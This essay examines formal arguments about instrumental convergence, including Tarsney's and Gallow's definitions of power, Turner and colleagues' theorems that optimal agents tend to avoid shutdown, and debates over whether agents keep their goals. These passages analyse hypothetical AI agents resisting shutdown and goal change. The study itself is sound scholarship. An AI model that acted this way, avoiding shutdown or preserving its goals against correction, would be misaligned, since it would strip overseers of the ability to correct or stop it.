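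Blackwell's theorem is that three conditions are equivalent: one experiment is more informative than another, you can produce the second from the first by adding noise that doesn't depend on the true state, and every decision maker does at least as well with the first, whatever her prior beliefs and losses. In 1951 Blackwell showed that if you can produce one experiment from another by adding such noise, the original is more informative, but he proved the converse only for two states of the world. Sherman and Stein then proved it for experiments with finitely many results. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof that removed this restriction. A modern version by Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, assumes finitely many states and a closed, bounded set of actions among which the decision maker can randomise. He points out that if she couldn't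 randomise, pure noise could seem useful because she could use it to randomise her choice.

In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), the economist David Kreps starts with a person's preferences and works back to goals. The person chooses a menu now and one item from it later. Kreps assumes she considers any menu at least as good as each of its subsets, and he allows her to prefer two menus combined to either alone. *Closure operators* (2022) sets out his other condition: if adding some items to a menu makes no difference to her, adding them to a larger menu that contains the first makes no difference either.

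For a finite set of items, a person who ranks all menus consistently and meets both conditions chooses as if she were unsure of her future tastes. In Sadowski's formula, the value of a menu *A* is the sum, over her possible tastes *s*, of π(*s*) × max *u*ₛ(*x*), where π(*s*) is the weight of taste *s*, *u*ₛ(*x*) is the value of item *x* under that taste, and the maximum is over the items in *A*. If she thinks she is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and a drink is worth 1 if she wants it and 0 if not, a menu with only one of them is worth 0.5 and a menu with both is worth 1.

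Kreps's chooser is in effect forecasting her own tastes, weighting the possibilities as the forecaster assigns probabilities to a random agent's goals. But Tarsney's agent already knows what it wants, so it sees no value in keeping an option it won't use. A forecaster who imagines herself in the agent's place may want to keep both *a* and *b* available because of her own uncertainty about its goals.

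Rationality doesn't require Kreps's first condition, either. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends his analysis to people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves, as a dieter might prefer a menu without cake. Gallow adds that a longer menu takes more effort to choose from and may provoke other people's resentment. Tarsney's agent has none of these reasons to want fewer options. It expects to keep its utilities and go on maximising, deliberating takes it no effort, and the tree would have to represent any resentment as a change in the lotteries the agent can reach.

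### Survival and resources

Tarsney argues that inclusion and interiority also apply to surviving and acquiring resources. A dead agent can no longer act, so it has only one lottery available. If a living agent could get that same lottery by doing nothing, its options include the dead agent's. Usually the living agent could also shift the probabilities in every direction from that lottery, so survival is better by interiority too.

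He describes the premise as a modest idealisation, but whether it is true depends on the case. Being alive and idle can affect the rest of the world differently from being dead. A person who wants her children to receive her life insurance payment can't get it for them by staying alive and doing nothing. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to kill itself. The outcome it wants is missing from the position that is supposed to include every outcome.

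Tarsney counts money, energy and computing power under interiority because they improve an agent's chances of getting whatever it wants, but admits that this link is more tenuous. Interiority requires the agent to be able to raise and lower the probability of every outcome. If there is even one outcome whose probability it can't change, its region has no width in that direction and so no interior. More money wouldn't help an agent that cares only whether a distant star explodes.

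Acquiring resources also takes time. One of Gallow's examples is an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. If it stops to gather resources on the way, it may deliver the milk more reliably, but it can't deliver it as early. Its new position therefore doesn't include the one it left, so neither proposition applies.

Tarsney accepts that real choices will rarely, if ever, satisfy either relation exactly, because nearly every action closes off something that another leaves open. He compares his results with Good's theorem, which people find instructive even though information is almost never free. The comparison is fair, but a forecaster must still show that the real choice is close enough to the ideal one for the agent to have the same preference. That depends on how much the agent stands to gain and on what it gives up.

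### Is power useful by definition?

Gallow objects that one can define power so that it is trivially useful. If power means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, it is bound to be useful. But free birthday candles, or the ability to dance the Macarena without giving anything up, would be useful in the same sense, and nobody infers that superintelligent machines will carry candles and dance.

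Unlike the definition Gallow attacks, Tarsney's definitions don't mention the agent's goals, so you can check whether one set of lotteries includes another without knowing what the agent wants. Tarsney grants that the proofs are elementary, but replies that the results also have implications for behaviour, since an agent that strictly prefers a position will give something up or take some risk to reach it.

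The three-outcome example supports his claim. Suppose the agent can either keep its even lottery or take a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of its worst outcome and a 90 per cent chance of keeping the lottery and being able to move 0.1 of probability from one outcome to another. On a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, the even lottery is worth at most 0.667, when the middle outcome is as good as the best one. The gamble is then worth 0.9 × (0.667 + 0.1) = 0.69. If the even lottery is worth less, the gamble's advantage is larger. So every agent with a preference among the outcomes takes the gamble, although how much more risk it would accept depends on its utilities.

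This reply protects Proposition 2 better than Proposition 1. A position with free birthday candles includes the same position without them, provided that the agent can leave them unused, so Proposition 1 applies if the candles make any new lottery available. If the candles cost anything, only agents with a use for them will take them. Similarly, any charge for choosing *Q* over *P* deters all the indifferent agents, and the probability of choosing *Q* drops from 75 per cent to below 50, because *Q* led only when those agents tossed a coin. For inclusion, Tarsney claims only that an agent may be willing to pay, and Gallow could say the same about the candles.

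Interiority excludes the candles because they don't help every agent. It remains to be shown that something else does, and no definition can settle this question about the world. The propositions also don't establish what an agent would do with its power. Thorstad makes this point about an earlier definition by Alexander Turner and colleagues, under which an agent has more power when it can expect to achieve its goals better. He isn't surprised that agents would seek power in this sense, but an agent could seek it to benefit humanity or to drink green tea.

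### When outcomes record the act

Both propositions require that different acts can lead to the same outcomes. In a grand-world decision they can't, because each outcome is defined partly by the act that led to it. Position *P* now offers "*a*, having chosen *P*", while *Q* offers "*a*, having chosen *Q*" and "*b*, having chosen *Q*". The two positions have no lottery in common, so neither includes the other. Every lottery in *Q* gives zero probability to "*a*, having chosen *P*", so all of *Q* lies on the boundary of the set of all lotteries, and interiority fails too.

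Agents that were indifferent between *P* and *Q* may now care which one they choose. As with an aversion to seeking power, a strong enough dislike of the act can outweigh any advantage of the position. The near certainty of Proposition 2 therefore holds only if the forecaster can set an upper bound on how strong such dislikes are.

The older theorems have the same weakness, because people may prefer not to know something, or not to be offered a choice, for its own sake. *Q* still leads to two outcomes and *P* to only one. Whether this makes *Q* the more likely choice depends on how the forecaster thinks the utilities of those three outcomes are related.

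## Does having more options later make an early choice likely?

Suppose an agent can go through one of two doors. The first leads to outcome *a*, and the second leads to a choice between *b* and *c*. Neither door gives access to everything behind the other, so an agent that likes *a* best will take the first door. But there are six ways to rank three outcomes without ties, and four of them put *b* or *c* on top. If the forecaster considers all six equally likely, as permutation symmetry requires, the agent has a two in three chance of taking the second door.

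The same reasoning applies when *P* offers only *a*, *Q* offers *a* or *b*, and outcomes record the act, so that *P* leads to one outcome and *Q* to two others. If the forecaster treats the three outcomes as unrelated, the agent again has a two in three chance of choosing *Q*. If agents care about almost nothing except the act, the probability rises to 75 per cent, because the half that prefer *b* choose *Q* and slight preferences about other things divide the other half evenly between *P* and *Q*. If agents have only very slight preferences about the act, *Q*'s two outcomes are about equally good for any given agent, and the probability falls to 50 per cent. An extra option raises the probability only if the agent might value it differently from the options it already has.

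### Take or wait

In Gallow's example, an agent is offered one prize a day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. With *n* prizes there are *n* plans, and only one of them is to take the first day's prize. If each prize is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the probability that it waits on the first day is 1 − 1/*n*, which is 67 per cent with three prizes, 90 per cent with ten and 99 per cent with a hundred. Each plan still has a probability of 1/*n*, so with many prizes a forecaster can be nearly certain that the agent will wait but have almost no idea which prize it is waiting for.

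This effect can be much larger than the bias against leaving things to chance, but the argument for it assumes that the agent loses nothing by waiting. Suppose the utilities of the prizes are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and that waiting on the first day lowers every agent's utility by 0.2. With three prizes, the probability of waiting falls from 67 to 47 per cent. With ten, it falls from 90 to 70 per cent. So the forecaster also needs to know how much the agent would give up to keep its options open. Thorstad makes this point about machines, which might value keeping their options open, but not enough to cause a catastrophe to do so.

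### Relabelling the goals

Counting favourites is easy when every plan ends in its own certain prize, but harder when an agent passes through many situations and cares about what happens along the way. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) developed a way to count them in the harder case.

Turner and colleagues use Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where machines learn from rewards. A Markov decision process has a finite set of states and actions, and each action in each state gives fixed probabilities for the next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent receives that number each time it is in the state. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, so a low γ makes later rewards count for much less. A policy specifies an action for every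 state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total discounted reward. Turner and colleagues fix the states, actions and probabilities but vary the reward function, much as a forecaster may know an agent's situation but not its goals.

A policy's visit distribution lists the expected number of visits to each state, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards. For example, if γ is 0.5, an agent that stays in one state forever makes 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 discounted visits to it and none to any other. A policy's expected reward is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by its discounted visits. If you divide a visit distribution by its total, which is always 1/(1 − γ), you get a lottery over states. So the set of visit distributions available from a state corresponds to what we have been calling a position, and the reward function corresponds to a utility function.

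One set of visit distributions contains a copy of another if a single relabelling of states, which swaps states in pairs or leaves them unchanged, turns every member of the second set into a member of the first. In the paper's main illustration, an agent that goes left can later stay in one state for ever or alternate between that state and a neighbouring one. An agent that goes right has the mirror image of these options, and can also stay for ever in the neighbouring state on its side. If you swap each state on the left with its counterpart on the right, every option on the left becomes an option on the right.

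If a reward function makes going left strictly better, swapping its rewards in the same way makes going right strictly better, because going right is now worth at least as much as going left was, and going left is worth at most as much as going right was. Each reward function that favours left has a different swapped version that favours right. So among all the ways to distribute a given list of rewards over the states, those that favour left can't outnumber those that favour right.

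This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they claim that "most" reward functions favour going right. Among the permutations of any reward function, at least as many favour going right as favour the alternative. If going right also offers something extra that is uniquely best under some reward function, then for at least one list of rewards, more permutations favour going right than favour the alternative.

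The two doors show how the count works if only the final outcomes matter. Rewards of 1, 0.3 and 0 can be arranged in six ways, of which four favour the second door and two the first. Rewards of 1, 0 and 0 can be arranged in three ways, of which two favour the second door and one the first. Rewards of 1, 1 and 0 also have three arrangements, of which one favours the second door and two are ties. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements may be more likely than others in practice, so a forecaster has to assume something like permutation symmetry to turn the count into a probability.

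### Patience and shutdown

Suppose that the second door opens onto a hallway, where the agent spends one step before going to *b* or *c*, and that each of the three outcomes lasts for ever. A very impatient agent compares only *a* with the hallway, so the later choice doesn't affect its decision. If the rewards of *a*, *b*, *c* and the hallway are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that the agent takes the second door is 1/2 + γ/6. This chance rises from 50 per cent when γ is 0 to 58 per cent when γ is 0.5, and approaches 67 per cent as γ approaches 1.

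Turner and colleagues' most widely applicable theorem concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Only the long-run share of time an agent spends in each state matters to this average, so a finite time in a hallway doesn't affect the result. If one set of long-run possibilities contains a copy of another, most reward functions favour ending up in the larger set, as long as no state in either set also appears in the remaining possibilities worth considering.

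It follows that most reward functions don't favour ending up permanently in any particular state when others are available. The paper applies this to the video game Pac-Man. A player that dies at once stays in one "game over" state for ever, while a player that survives can reach thousands of other long-run possibilities. So most reward functions make it optimal to avoid immediate death, even though most don't resemble the game's real scoring system.

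The theorem applies equally to any other state. A robot that can stand anywhere in a room will probably not stay at its exact centre forever, but it may well cross the centre on the way to somewhere else. It can't pass through shutdown like this, so to end up anywhere else, it has to avoid shutdown.

The usual argument for the same conclusion starts from the premise that staying alive helps an agent achieve particular goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that an agent may have several goals, and that what helps with one may not serve them all taken together. The count avoids this objection because each reward function already represents everything the agent cares about. However, it shows only where optimal agents tend to end up. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that patient agents also tend to accumulate resources. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial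 Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the results to many agents that don't optimise and finds that the tendency strengthens as more power is at stake.

### An average measure of power

The same paper also gives a numerical measure of power, written POWER, which is roughly how well an agent in a given state could do on average across many possible goals. In symbols,

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

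Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, *V*(*s*, γ) is the highest expected total reward the agent can get from *s*, and E averages over the forecaster's distribution of reward functions. Turner and colleagues subtract *R*(*s*) because the agent can't control where it already is. The factor (1 − γ)/γ rescales the remaining rewards so their weights add up to 1.

An agent in a terminal state can never leave, so all its future reward comes from that state. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the average is 1/2. In a state where the agent can either stay or move to a second state and remain there, it picks whichever has the higher reward. The higher of two such rewards averages 2/3, so the POWER of this state is 2/3 at every discount rate. If the agent can visit the second state only on every other step, POWER approaches 7/12, or about 0.58, as γ approaches 1.

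POWER depends on the distribution over reward functions. A forecaster who knows that the agent gets a reward only in the terminal state must assign that state the maximum POWER. To claim that one state has more POWER than another for "most" distributions, Turner and colleagues again have to count permutations.

Most agents may avoid a position even when its average value is higher. Suppose one position is worth 0.05 less than another to nine agents in ten, and 0.6 more to the tenth. Its average value is 0.015 higher, yet 90 per cent of agents avoid it. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking POWER is a detour under most reward functions, and explain that the probability of a choice behaves more like a median than an average.

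### Relabelled positions

Turner and colleagues assume that an agent values a history only as the sum of the rewards for its states. Tarsney considers this a fairly specific assumption about final goals, so he applies relabelling to positions in ordinary decision trees. Under his third definition of power, permuted inclusion, one position gives an agent more power than another if it contains a relabelled copy of the other and at least one further lottery.

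His Proposition 3 is that permuted inclusion is weakly but not strictly convergent. Under permutation symmetry, an agent is as likely to prefer a position to its relabelled copy as the other way round. Adding lotteries to the copy can't make it worse, so the agent is at least as likely to choose the larger position, but not necessarily more likely.

In Tarsney's counterexample, going up leads to a lottery that gives *a*, *b* and *c* probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down leads to a choice between two lotteries, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping *a* and *b* turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower ones, so going down offers more by permuted inclusion. But *c* has the same probability in all three lotteries, so an agent that prefers *a* to *b* goes up and one that prefers *b* to *a* goes down. The extra lottery benefits only agents that would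 have gone down anyway, so the odds of going up or down remain even.

For better than even odds, Tarsney requires the larger position to surround the relabelled copy of the smaller one with a margin in every direction. By Proposition 4, this relation, permuted interiority, is strictly but not absolutely convergent. Suppose one position offers only a lottery with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for *a*, *b* and *c*. A second position starts from 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and lets the agent move up to 0.01 of probability from any one outcome to any other. Swapping *a* and *b* in the first lottery puts it in the middle of the second position.

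An agent with a utility of 1 for *a* and 0 for the others will still choose the first position, which is worth 0.8 to it, over the second, which is worth at most 0.11. So permuted interiority doesn't give near certainty. (Tarsney's own example doesn't quite establish this. It has four outcomes, and its larger position offers only *a*, *b* or a mixture of the two, so that position has no interior among all lotteries. His conclusion is right all the same.)

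On a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, the second position is worth 0.7 × (*u*(*b*) − *u*(*a*)) + 0.01 more than the first. An agent that prefers *a* to *b* therefore still chooses the second position if the difference is less than 1/70. These agents make the second position the more likely choice. Tarsney proves in general that there will always be some agents like them, but there may be very few. If the three utilities are independent and uniform, the probability of choosing the second position is about 50.5 per cent.

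Permuted inclusion still applies in grand-world decisions, where ordinary inclusion fails, because *Q* can offer a relabelled copy of "*a*, having chosen *P*" even though it can't offer the original. The counts for the doors and the prizes carry over in the same way. Permuted interiority doesn't carry over, because *Q* still has no interior. Unlike ordinary inclusion, permuted inclusion also depends on permutation symmetry.

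### More choices or a longer life?

In Pac-Man, the player has to stay alive to have more options. Gallow describes a case where an agent has to risk death to have more options. The agent can take a safe option, which guarantees its survival and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it chooses again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, and all the others begin with roulette, so Gallow concludes that the agent will probably play roulette.

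The size of the effect depends on the number of rounds. With at most two rounds, the agent can stop at once, play one round and then stop, or play both. If each plan were equally likely to be best, the probability of playing would be 67 per cent. But longer plans depend more on chance, so they are less likely to be best. If the utilities of the five possible histories are independent and follow the same normal distribution, the probability of playing is 64 per cent. Allowing a third round raises it to 70 per cent.

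This forecaster has no reason to think that the agent dislikes dying, and sees only that more histories begin with roulette than with the safe option. The case is artificial, because a living agent normally has further choices and Gallow's safe option removes them. But it shows that a bias towards acts that may lead to more choices can favour risking death, depending on the decision tree.

Gallow thinks the strength of this bias may also depend on how the agent plans. A resolute agent chooses the best plan at the start and sticks to it, even if a different act later looks better. A sophisticated agent works backwards, predicting what it will do at each later point and taking that as given. The agent that gave up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing a prediction was sophisticated, because it expected that it wouldn't hand over a paperclip once it had heard the prediction. A resolute agent that otherwise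 reasoned the same way would keep the 90, hand over one as planned and end up with 99. An agent that can commit itself in advance, as Ulysses did by having himself tied to the mast, behaves like a resolute one.

According to Gallow, a sophisticated agent is more likely than a resolute one to take the safe option in Russian roulette. This seems wrong for the agents considered here. If an agent's utilities don't change and the odds don't depend on what it will choose later, the best plan at the start remains best at every later point, so both kinds of agent are equally likely to play. Gallow may find a difference because he assumes that the resolute agent is equally likely to choose any plan, which leaves out the extra uncertainty in the longer plans.

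### Keeping one's goals

The two ways of planning can lead to different choices when an agent's goals may change. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent will later choose between *a* and *b*, but can first change its desires so that it prefers *a*. Suppose it cares only about which of the two it gets. If it now prefers *b*, it does better to keep its desires. If it already prefers *a*, it will get *a* whether or not it changes them. If agents that prefer *a* decide by coin toss, 75 per cent of all agents keep their desires, the same figure as for inclusion.

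The agent may also care whether its desires change. There are then four possible worlds, since it can keep or change its desires and get *a* or *b*. A sophisticated agent knows that it will choose *a* if it changes its desires. Changing them leads to one world, while keeping them lets it choose between two, as with the two doors. Gallow concludes only that the agent is more than 50 per cent likely to keep its desires. If the utilities of the worlds are independent and have the same distribution, the probability that it keeps them is two in three.

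A resolute agent could change its desires and still take *b* if it had planned to. Both options would then lead to a choice of two worlds, and the probability of keeping its desires would be only 50 per cent. So in this grand-world case, keeping one's desires is an advantage only if the agent cannot commit its later self.

Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but he gives an exception. Suppose an agent wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button will make it want to press only the right one, and pressing the right button will make it want to press only the left one. To preserve its goal, the agent would have to keep pressing the right button and never press the left.

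In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes it as adopting suitable means to one's ends. Southan and colleagues argue that abandoning a goal doesn't make an agent fail to take a required means to any goal it has. Once the agent has dropped the goal, neglecting it isn't a failure by the agent's own standards.

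A critic adapted an example from *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* in the online discussion of Southan's post about the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button, she will lose this goal after the first day and never finish. On Southan and colleagues' view, she isn't irrational if she doesn't press it. The critic replied that she is irrational at the moment she decides not to, because she still wants the wall painted and is refusing to do something necessary for that.

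Southan and colleagues anticipated this objection and answered that an agent may set itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when it fails. The critic wasn't satisfied, because on the usual account an agent is irrational if it doesn't take the means to its goal, whether or not it ever fails at a goal it still has.

The critic is right about an expected-utility maximiser of the kind Tarsney describes. If Marian's present utility function assigns 1 to a blue wall and 0 to an unfinished one, pressing the button has the higher expected utility. But this assumes that she judges the future by her present goals, and other participants in the discussion pointed out that an agent might not. Suppose an agent wants paperclips and will make ten today. Tomorrow it will make ten of whatever it then wants, and it can choose to want cakes instead from then on. Judged by its present goal, keeping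 that goal is worth 20 and changing it is worth 10. If the agent judges each day by the goal it will have on that day, both choices are worth 20, and adopting a goal that is very easy to satisfy would be worth more than either.

Southan agreed in the discussion that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and said that the paper doesn't predict that agents will give up their goals. He also found it plausible that artificial agents will judge the future by their present goals. But he objected that this is a further assumption about the agent, which a forecaster can't derive from instrumental rationality alone.

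## Why can some options not be ranked by power?

Tarsney's four definitions of power leave many pairs of positions unranked. His Proposition 5 is that any ranking that covers every pair fails even the test for weak convergence. Such a ranking will somewhere place a position A above or level with a position B, even though a random agent is more likely to choose B under some distribution that meets his conditions. This rules out the complete ranking a forecaster would like, as well as the more useful alternative of a number for each position that shows how likely a random agent is to choose it.

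### A veto or a boost

The proof needs only one pair of positions, each with the same three possible outcomes. The first position gives the agent a veto, which lets it rule out any one outcome and have an equal chance of each of the other two. The second gives it a boost, which lets it pick one outcome to have a probability of 3/5, while the other two have 1/5 each.

Neither position includes the other, because only the boost can give an outcome a probability above 1/2 and only the veto can reduce an outcome's probability to zero. Relabelling the outcomes doesn't change this, because both positions treat all three alike.

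Suppose the agent's worst outcome has utility 0, its best has utility 1, and the middle one has utility *x*. The agent would use the veto on its worst outcome, so the veto is worth (1 + *x*)/2. It would use the boost on its best outcome, so the boost is worth (3 + *x*)/5. The veto is worth more exactly when *x* is greater than 1/3. An agent with *x* = 0.9 gets 0.95 from the veto and 0.78 from the boost, while one with *x* = 0.1 gets 0.55 from the veto and 0.62 from the boost.

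Permutation symmetry makes each outcome equally likely to be the middle one, but doesn't restrict *x*, which is how good the middle one is. Tarsney considers two extreme forecasters. One is sure that the agent finds two outcomes equally good and the third worthless, so *x* is 1 and the agent takes the veto. The other is sure that the agent values only one outcome, so *x* is 0 and the agent takes the boost. Both forecasters break the rule that every region of utility functions must have some probability, but they can meet it by spreading a tiny probability over all the other utility functions, and each will still be almost certain of the agent's choice.

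### What further assumptions add

Tarsney leaves numerical predictions to future research, but this example is simple enough to work out by hand. If the three utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, then *x* is also uniform, and the agent takes the veto with probability 2/3.

Gallow's conditions are weaker and give a weaker result. They imply that the distribution of *x* is symmetric about 1/2, because an agent's mirror image has 1 − *x* where the agent has *x*. For every agent with *x* below 1/3 there is an equally likely one with *x* above 2/3, so the probability of the veto is at least 1/2. If the utilities also follow the same normal distribution, it is about 68 per cent. (Gallow's theorem that any two acts are equally likely to win doesn't apply, since each position leaves the agent a further choice.)

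The prediction reverses if the forecaster thinks that most outcomes are nearly worthless to most agents. Suppose that *x* is uniform between 0 and 0.1 for three-quarters of agents, and uniform between 0 and 1 for the remaining quarter. Only agents in that quarter might take the veto, and they do so two times in three, so the overall probability falls to 17 per cent.

The number of outcomes matters too. In the general version of the example, the veto gives an even lottery over all the outcomes except one, and the boost makes one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The agent prefers the veto exactly when the outcomes other than the worst have an average utility above 2/3. If the utilities are independent and uniform, the chance of this falls quickly as outcomes are added.

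| Number of outcomes | Chance that the agent prefers the veto |
|---|---|
| 3 | 67% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 38% |
| 10 | 11% |

With ten outcomes, removing the worst one helps most agents only a little. So two forecasters who both treat utilities as independent and uniform can make opposite predictions because one has listed more outcomes than the other.

### Easy to please or hard to please

Tarsney explains the result by how easily an agent is pleased. An easily pleased agent finds most outcomes nearly as good as possible, so it mainly wants the power to protect itself against the few bad ones. If an agent is hard to please, most outcomes are nearly as bad as possible for it, and it mainly wants to make the few good ones more likely. A diner who will happily eat anything except liver would choose the veto, while one who only likes lobster would choose the boost.

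Other agents have utilities that cluster around the middle, with a few outliers, and Tarsney expects them to want control over the outliers. Still others sort outcomes into good and bad, with little in between, and mainly want to be sure of getting a good one.

Suppose there are six outcomes. One position lets the agent pick any three and get each with a probability of 1/3. Another lets it pick one outcome to get with a probability of 0.5, and each of the other five then has a probability of 0.1. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and three at 0 has an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 0.7 in the second, so it chooses the first. An agent that values one outcome at 1, four at 0.5 and one at 0 chooses the second, because its expected utilities are 0.67 and 0.7. Both agents' utilities average 0.5 across the six outcomes, so to predict the choice, the forecaster also needs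 to know how the utilities are spread.

Tarsney concludes that any definition of power worked out from first principles will either leave some positions unranked or fail to predict what agents choose. To do better, the forecaster needs fairly substantial information about how the agents acquired their utility functions.

### When a relabelled copy is more attractive

The difference between the two kinds of agent also reveals a gap in one of Tarsney's earlier proofs. His Proposition 3, about permuted inclusion, relies on the claim that a random agent is as likely to prefer a position to its relabelled copy as the reverse. This can be false if the relabelling moves three outcomes in a cycle. It is true if the relabelling swaps outcomes in pairs, as in Turner and colleagues' theorem, because repeating the swap restores the original.

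Consider three positions that each offer a single lottery over *a*, *b* and *c*.

| Position | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L* | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| *M* | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| *N* | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

*M* has the same probabilities as *L*, each moved one place to the right, so the two are equally powerful under permuted inclusion. Suppose each agent wants one outcome and finds the other two worthless, and each outcome is equally likely to be the one it wants. An agent that wants *a* prefers *L*, but agents that want *b* or *c* prefer *M*, so an agent prefers *M* with probability two-thirds. If instead each agent dislikes one outcome and is equally happy with the other two, it prefers *L* with probability two-thirds.

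So Proposition 3 holds only for relabellings that swap outcomes in pairs. The same restriction applies to Proposition 4, about permuted interiority, because its proof uses the same claim. The earlier examples, including the doors and the prizes, require only swaps, so their results still hold.

Among agents that want only one outcome, *M* is chosen over *L* two times in three, *N* over *M* just as often, and *L* over *N* more often than not, so the predictions form a cycle. Even a forecaster with a single distribution over goals can't always use such predictions to rank positions from most to least attractive, or to assign each position a number that increases with its popularity.

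### Measuring power with a number

Tarsney considers one such number, the highest probability the agent could give each event from a position, averaged over all events. An event is any set of outcomes, such as "*a* or *b*". The number is roughly the agent's average ability to bring something about, and it lets us compare any two positions.

For the veto and the boost, we can ignore the event with no outcomes and the event with all three, since they don't affect the comparison. That leaves three events with one outcome and three with two.

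| | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of any one outcome | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Highest probability of any pair | 1 | 0.8 |
| Average over the six events | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The measure therefore ranks the veto above the boost. But when three in four agents had a middle outcome that was nearly worthless to them, 83 per cent of all agents chose the boost. Averaging over single outcomes alone would rank the boost first, but would wrongly predict the choices of agents that are easy to please.

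The measure doesn't even predict the choices of the agents it implicitly averages over. The probability of an event is the expected utility of an agent that values every outcome in the event at 1 and every other outcome at 0, so the six events correspond to six agents. The three that value only one outcome choose the boost and the three that value two choose the veto, so an agent picked at random is equally likely to choose either. The veto has the higher average only because the agents that prefer it gain 0.2, while those that prefer the boost gain 0.1. POWER has the same weakness.

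### Counting the options

Economists have also tried to rank sets of options by how much freedom of choice they give a person. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1987) explains in *Freedom of Choice* that, under standard consumer theory, the value of the set of things a person can afford is the value of the one she chooses, so she would be just as well off if every other option disappeared. Sen argues that how much freedom she has is a separate question from how much that freedom contributes to her well-being.

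Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible axioms leave only one way to rank menus, which is to count the options. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, sets out the axioms and a short proof:

- All menus with a single option give equal freedom.
- A menu with two options gives more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
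- Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing an option they share, doesn't change how they compare.

The menus {*a*} and {*b*} rank equally by the first axiom. Adding *c* to both shows that {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *c*} rank equally, and repeating this step shows the same for all two-option menus. The menu {*a*, *b*} ranks above {*a*} by the second axiom. Adding *c* to both puts {*a*, *b*, *c*} above {*a*, *c*}, and therefore above every two-option menu. The same steps work for larger menus. Pattanaik and Xu assume that the ranking is transitive, but they don't need to assume that it covers every pair of menus.

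Foster relaxes the axioms to see which one matters most. If we allow that a second option might not add to freedom, the only other possible ranking is one that ranks all menus equally. If we also drop the part of the third axiom about removing options, we can count options up to some ceiling and ignore any beyond it. All these rankings treat every option alike, so Foster identifies the first axiom as the crucial one.

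When each option is a certain outcome, a forecaster can rank menus by counting their options. If two menus have no options in common, then, as with the two doors, an agent that is never indifferent between options is more likely to find its favourite on the longer menu, given permutation symmetry. If the menus overlap, we can ignore the options they share, and the longer menu is still the more likely choice. This ranking is complete, and it predicts choices between any two such menus, however easy or hard to please the agents are.

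It doesn't contradict Proposition 5, because Tarsney's positions can also offer lotteries. Foster cites the economist Walter Bossert, who observed that Pattanaik and Xu assume that there is no uncertainty and that people fully control what they get. Without this assumption, the first axiom is no longer a guide to choice. For example, one menu might offer only *a*, and another only an even lottery between *b* and *c*. Agents that want just one outcome choose the lottery two times in three, while agents that dislike just one outcome choose *a* two times in three. Although each menu has one option, the agents' goals determine which menu more of them prefer.

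### What the options are worth

Sen objects that counting ignores the options' worth. Foster adapts one of Sen's examples, with three options that everyone considers good ("great", "terrific" and "wonderful") and three that everyone considers bad ("bad", "awful" and "dismal"). Counting ranks the three bad options as giving as much freedom as the three good ones, and more than "great" alone. Sen thinks anyone who wants an overall measure of what a person is able to do must decide how much each ability matters, which he calls "inescapably evaluational".

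Others have objected that counting ignores how different the options are. *Freedom of choice* (Klemisch-Ahlert, 1993) compares counting with a criterion based on the range of the options, by which two very different options could offer more freedom than three similar ones.

If we know how a person ranks the options, we can take into account how good they are, but we may not be able to rank every pair of menus. In a ranking that Sen proposed in 1991, one menu offers at least as much freedom as another if each option on the second can be paired with a separate option on the first that is at least as good. This test can't rank the menu with only "great" against the menu with the three bad options, because the first has a better option and the second has more options. Foster calculates that with five options and no ties, about 15 per cent of comparisons leave the menus unranked.

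Freedom and preference are also difficult to combine in a single ranking. *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* examines Sen's suggestion of using preferences to supplement a ranking by freedom. The combined ranking is guaranteed to be transitive only if the person already prefers whichever of two menus gives more freedom.

Foster's own approach is closer to the forecaster's problem because it allows for several possible preferences. One menu is at least as good as another if, under every preference the person might have, its best option is at least as good as the other's. If only one preference is possible, we can rank all menus by their best options. If every preference is possible, one menu ranks above another only if it contains all the other's options and at least one more. Between these extremes, we can compare more menus as we learn more about what the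 person might want.

Sometimes we can compare menus even if the possible preferences disagree about every pair of options. In Foster's example, Kamala likes films with a lot of dancing on some nights and films with a lot of fighting on others. Film *w* has the most dancing relative to fighting, *z* has the least, and *x* and *y* fall in between. She ranks the four films in opposite orders in her two moods, but in either mood she would rather choose between *w* and *z* than between *x* and *y*.

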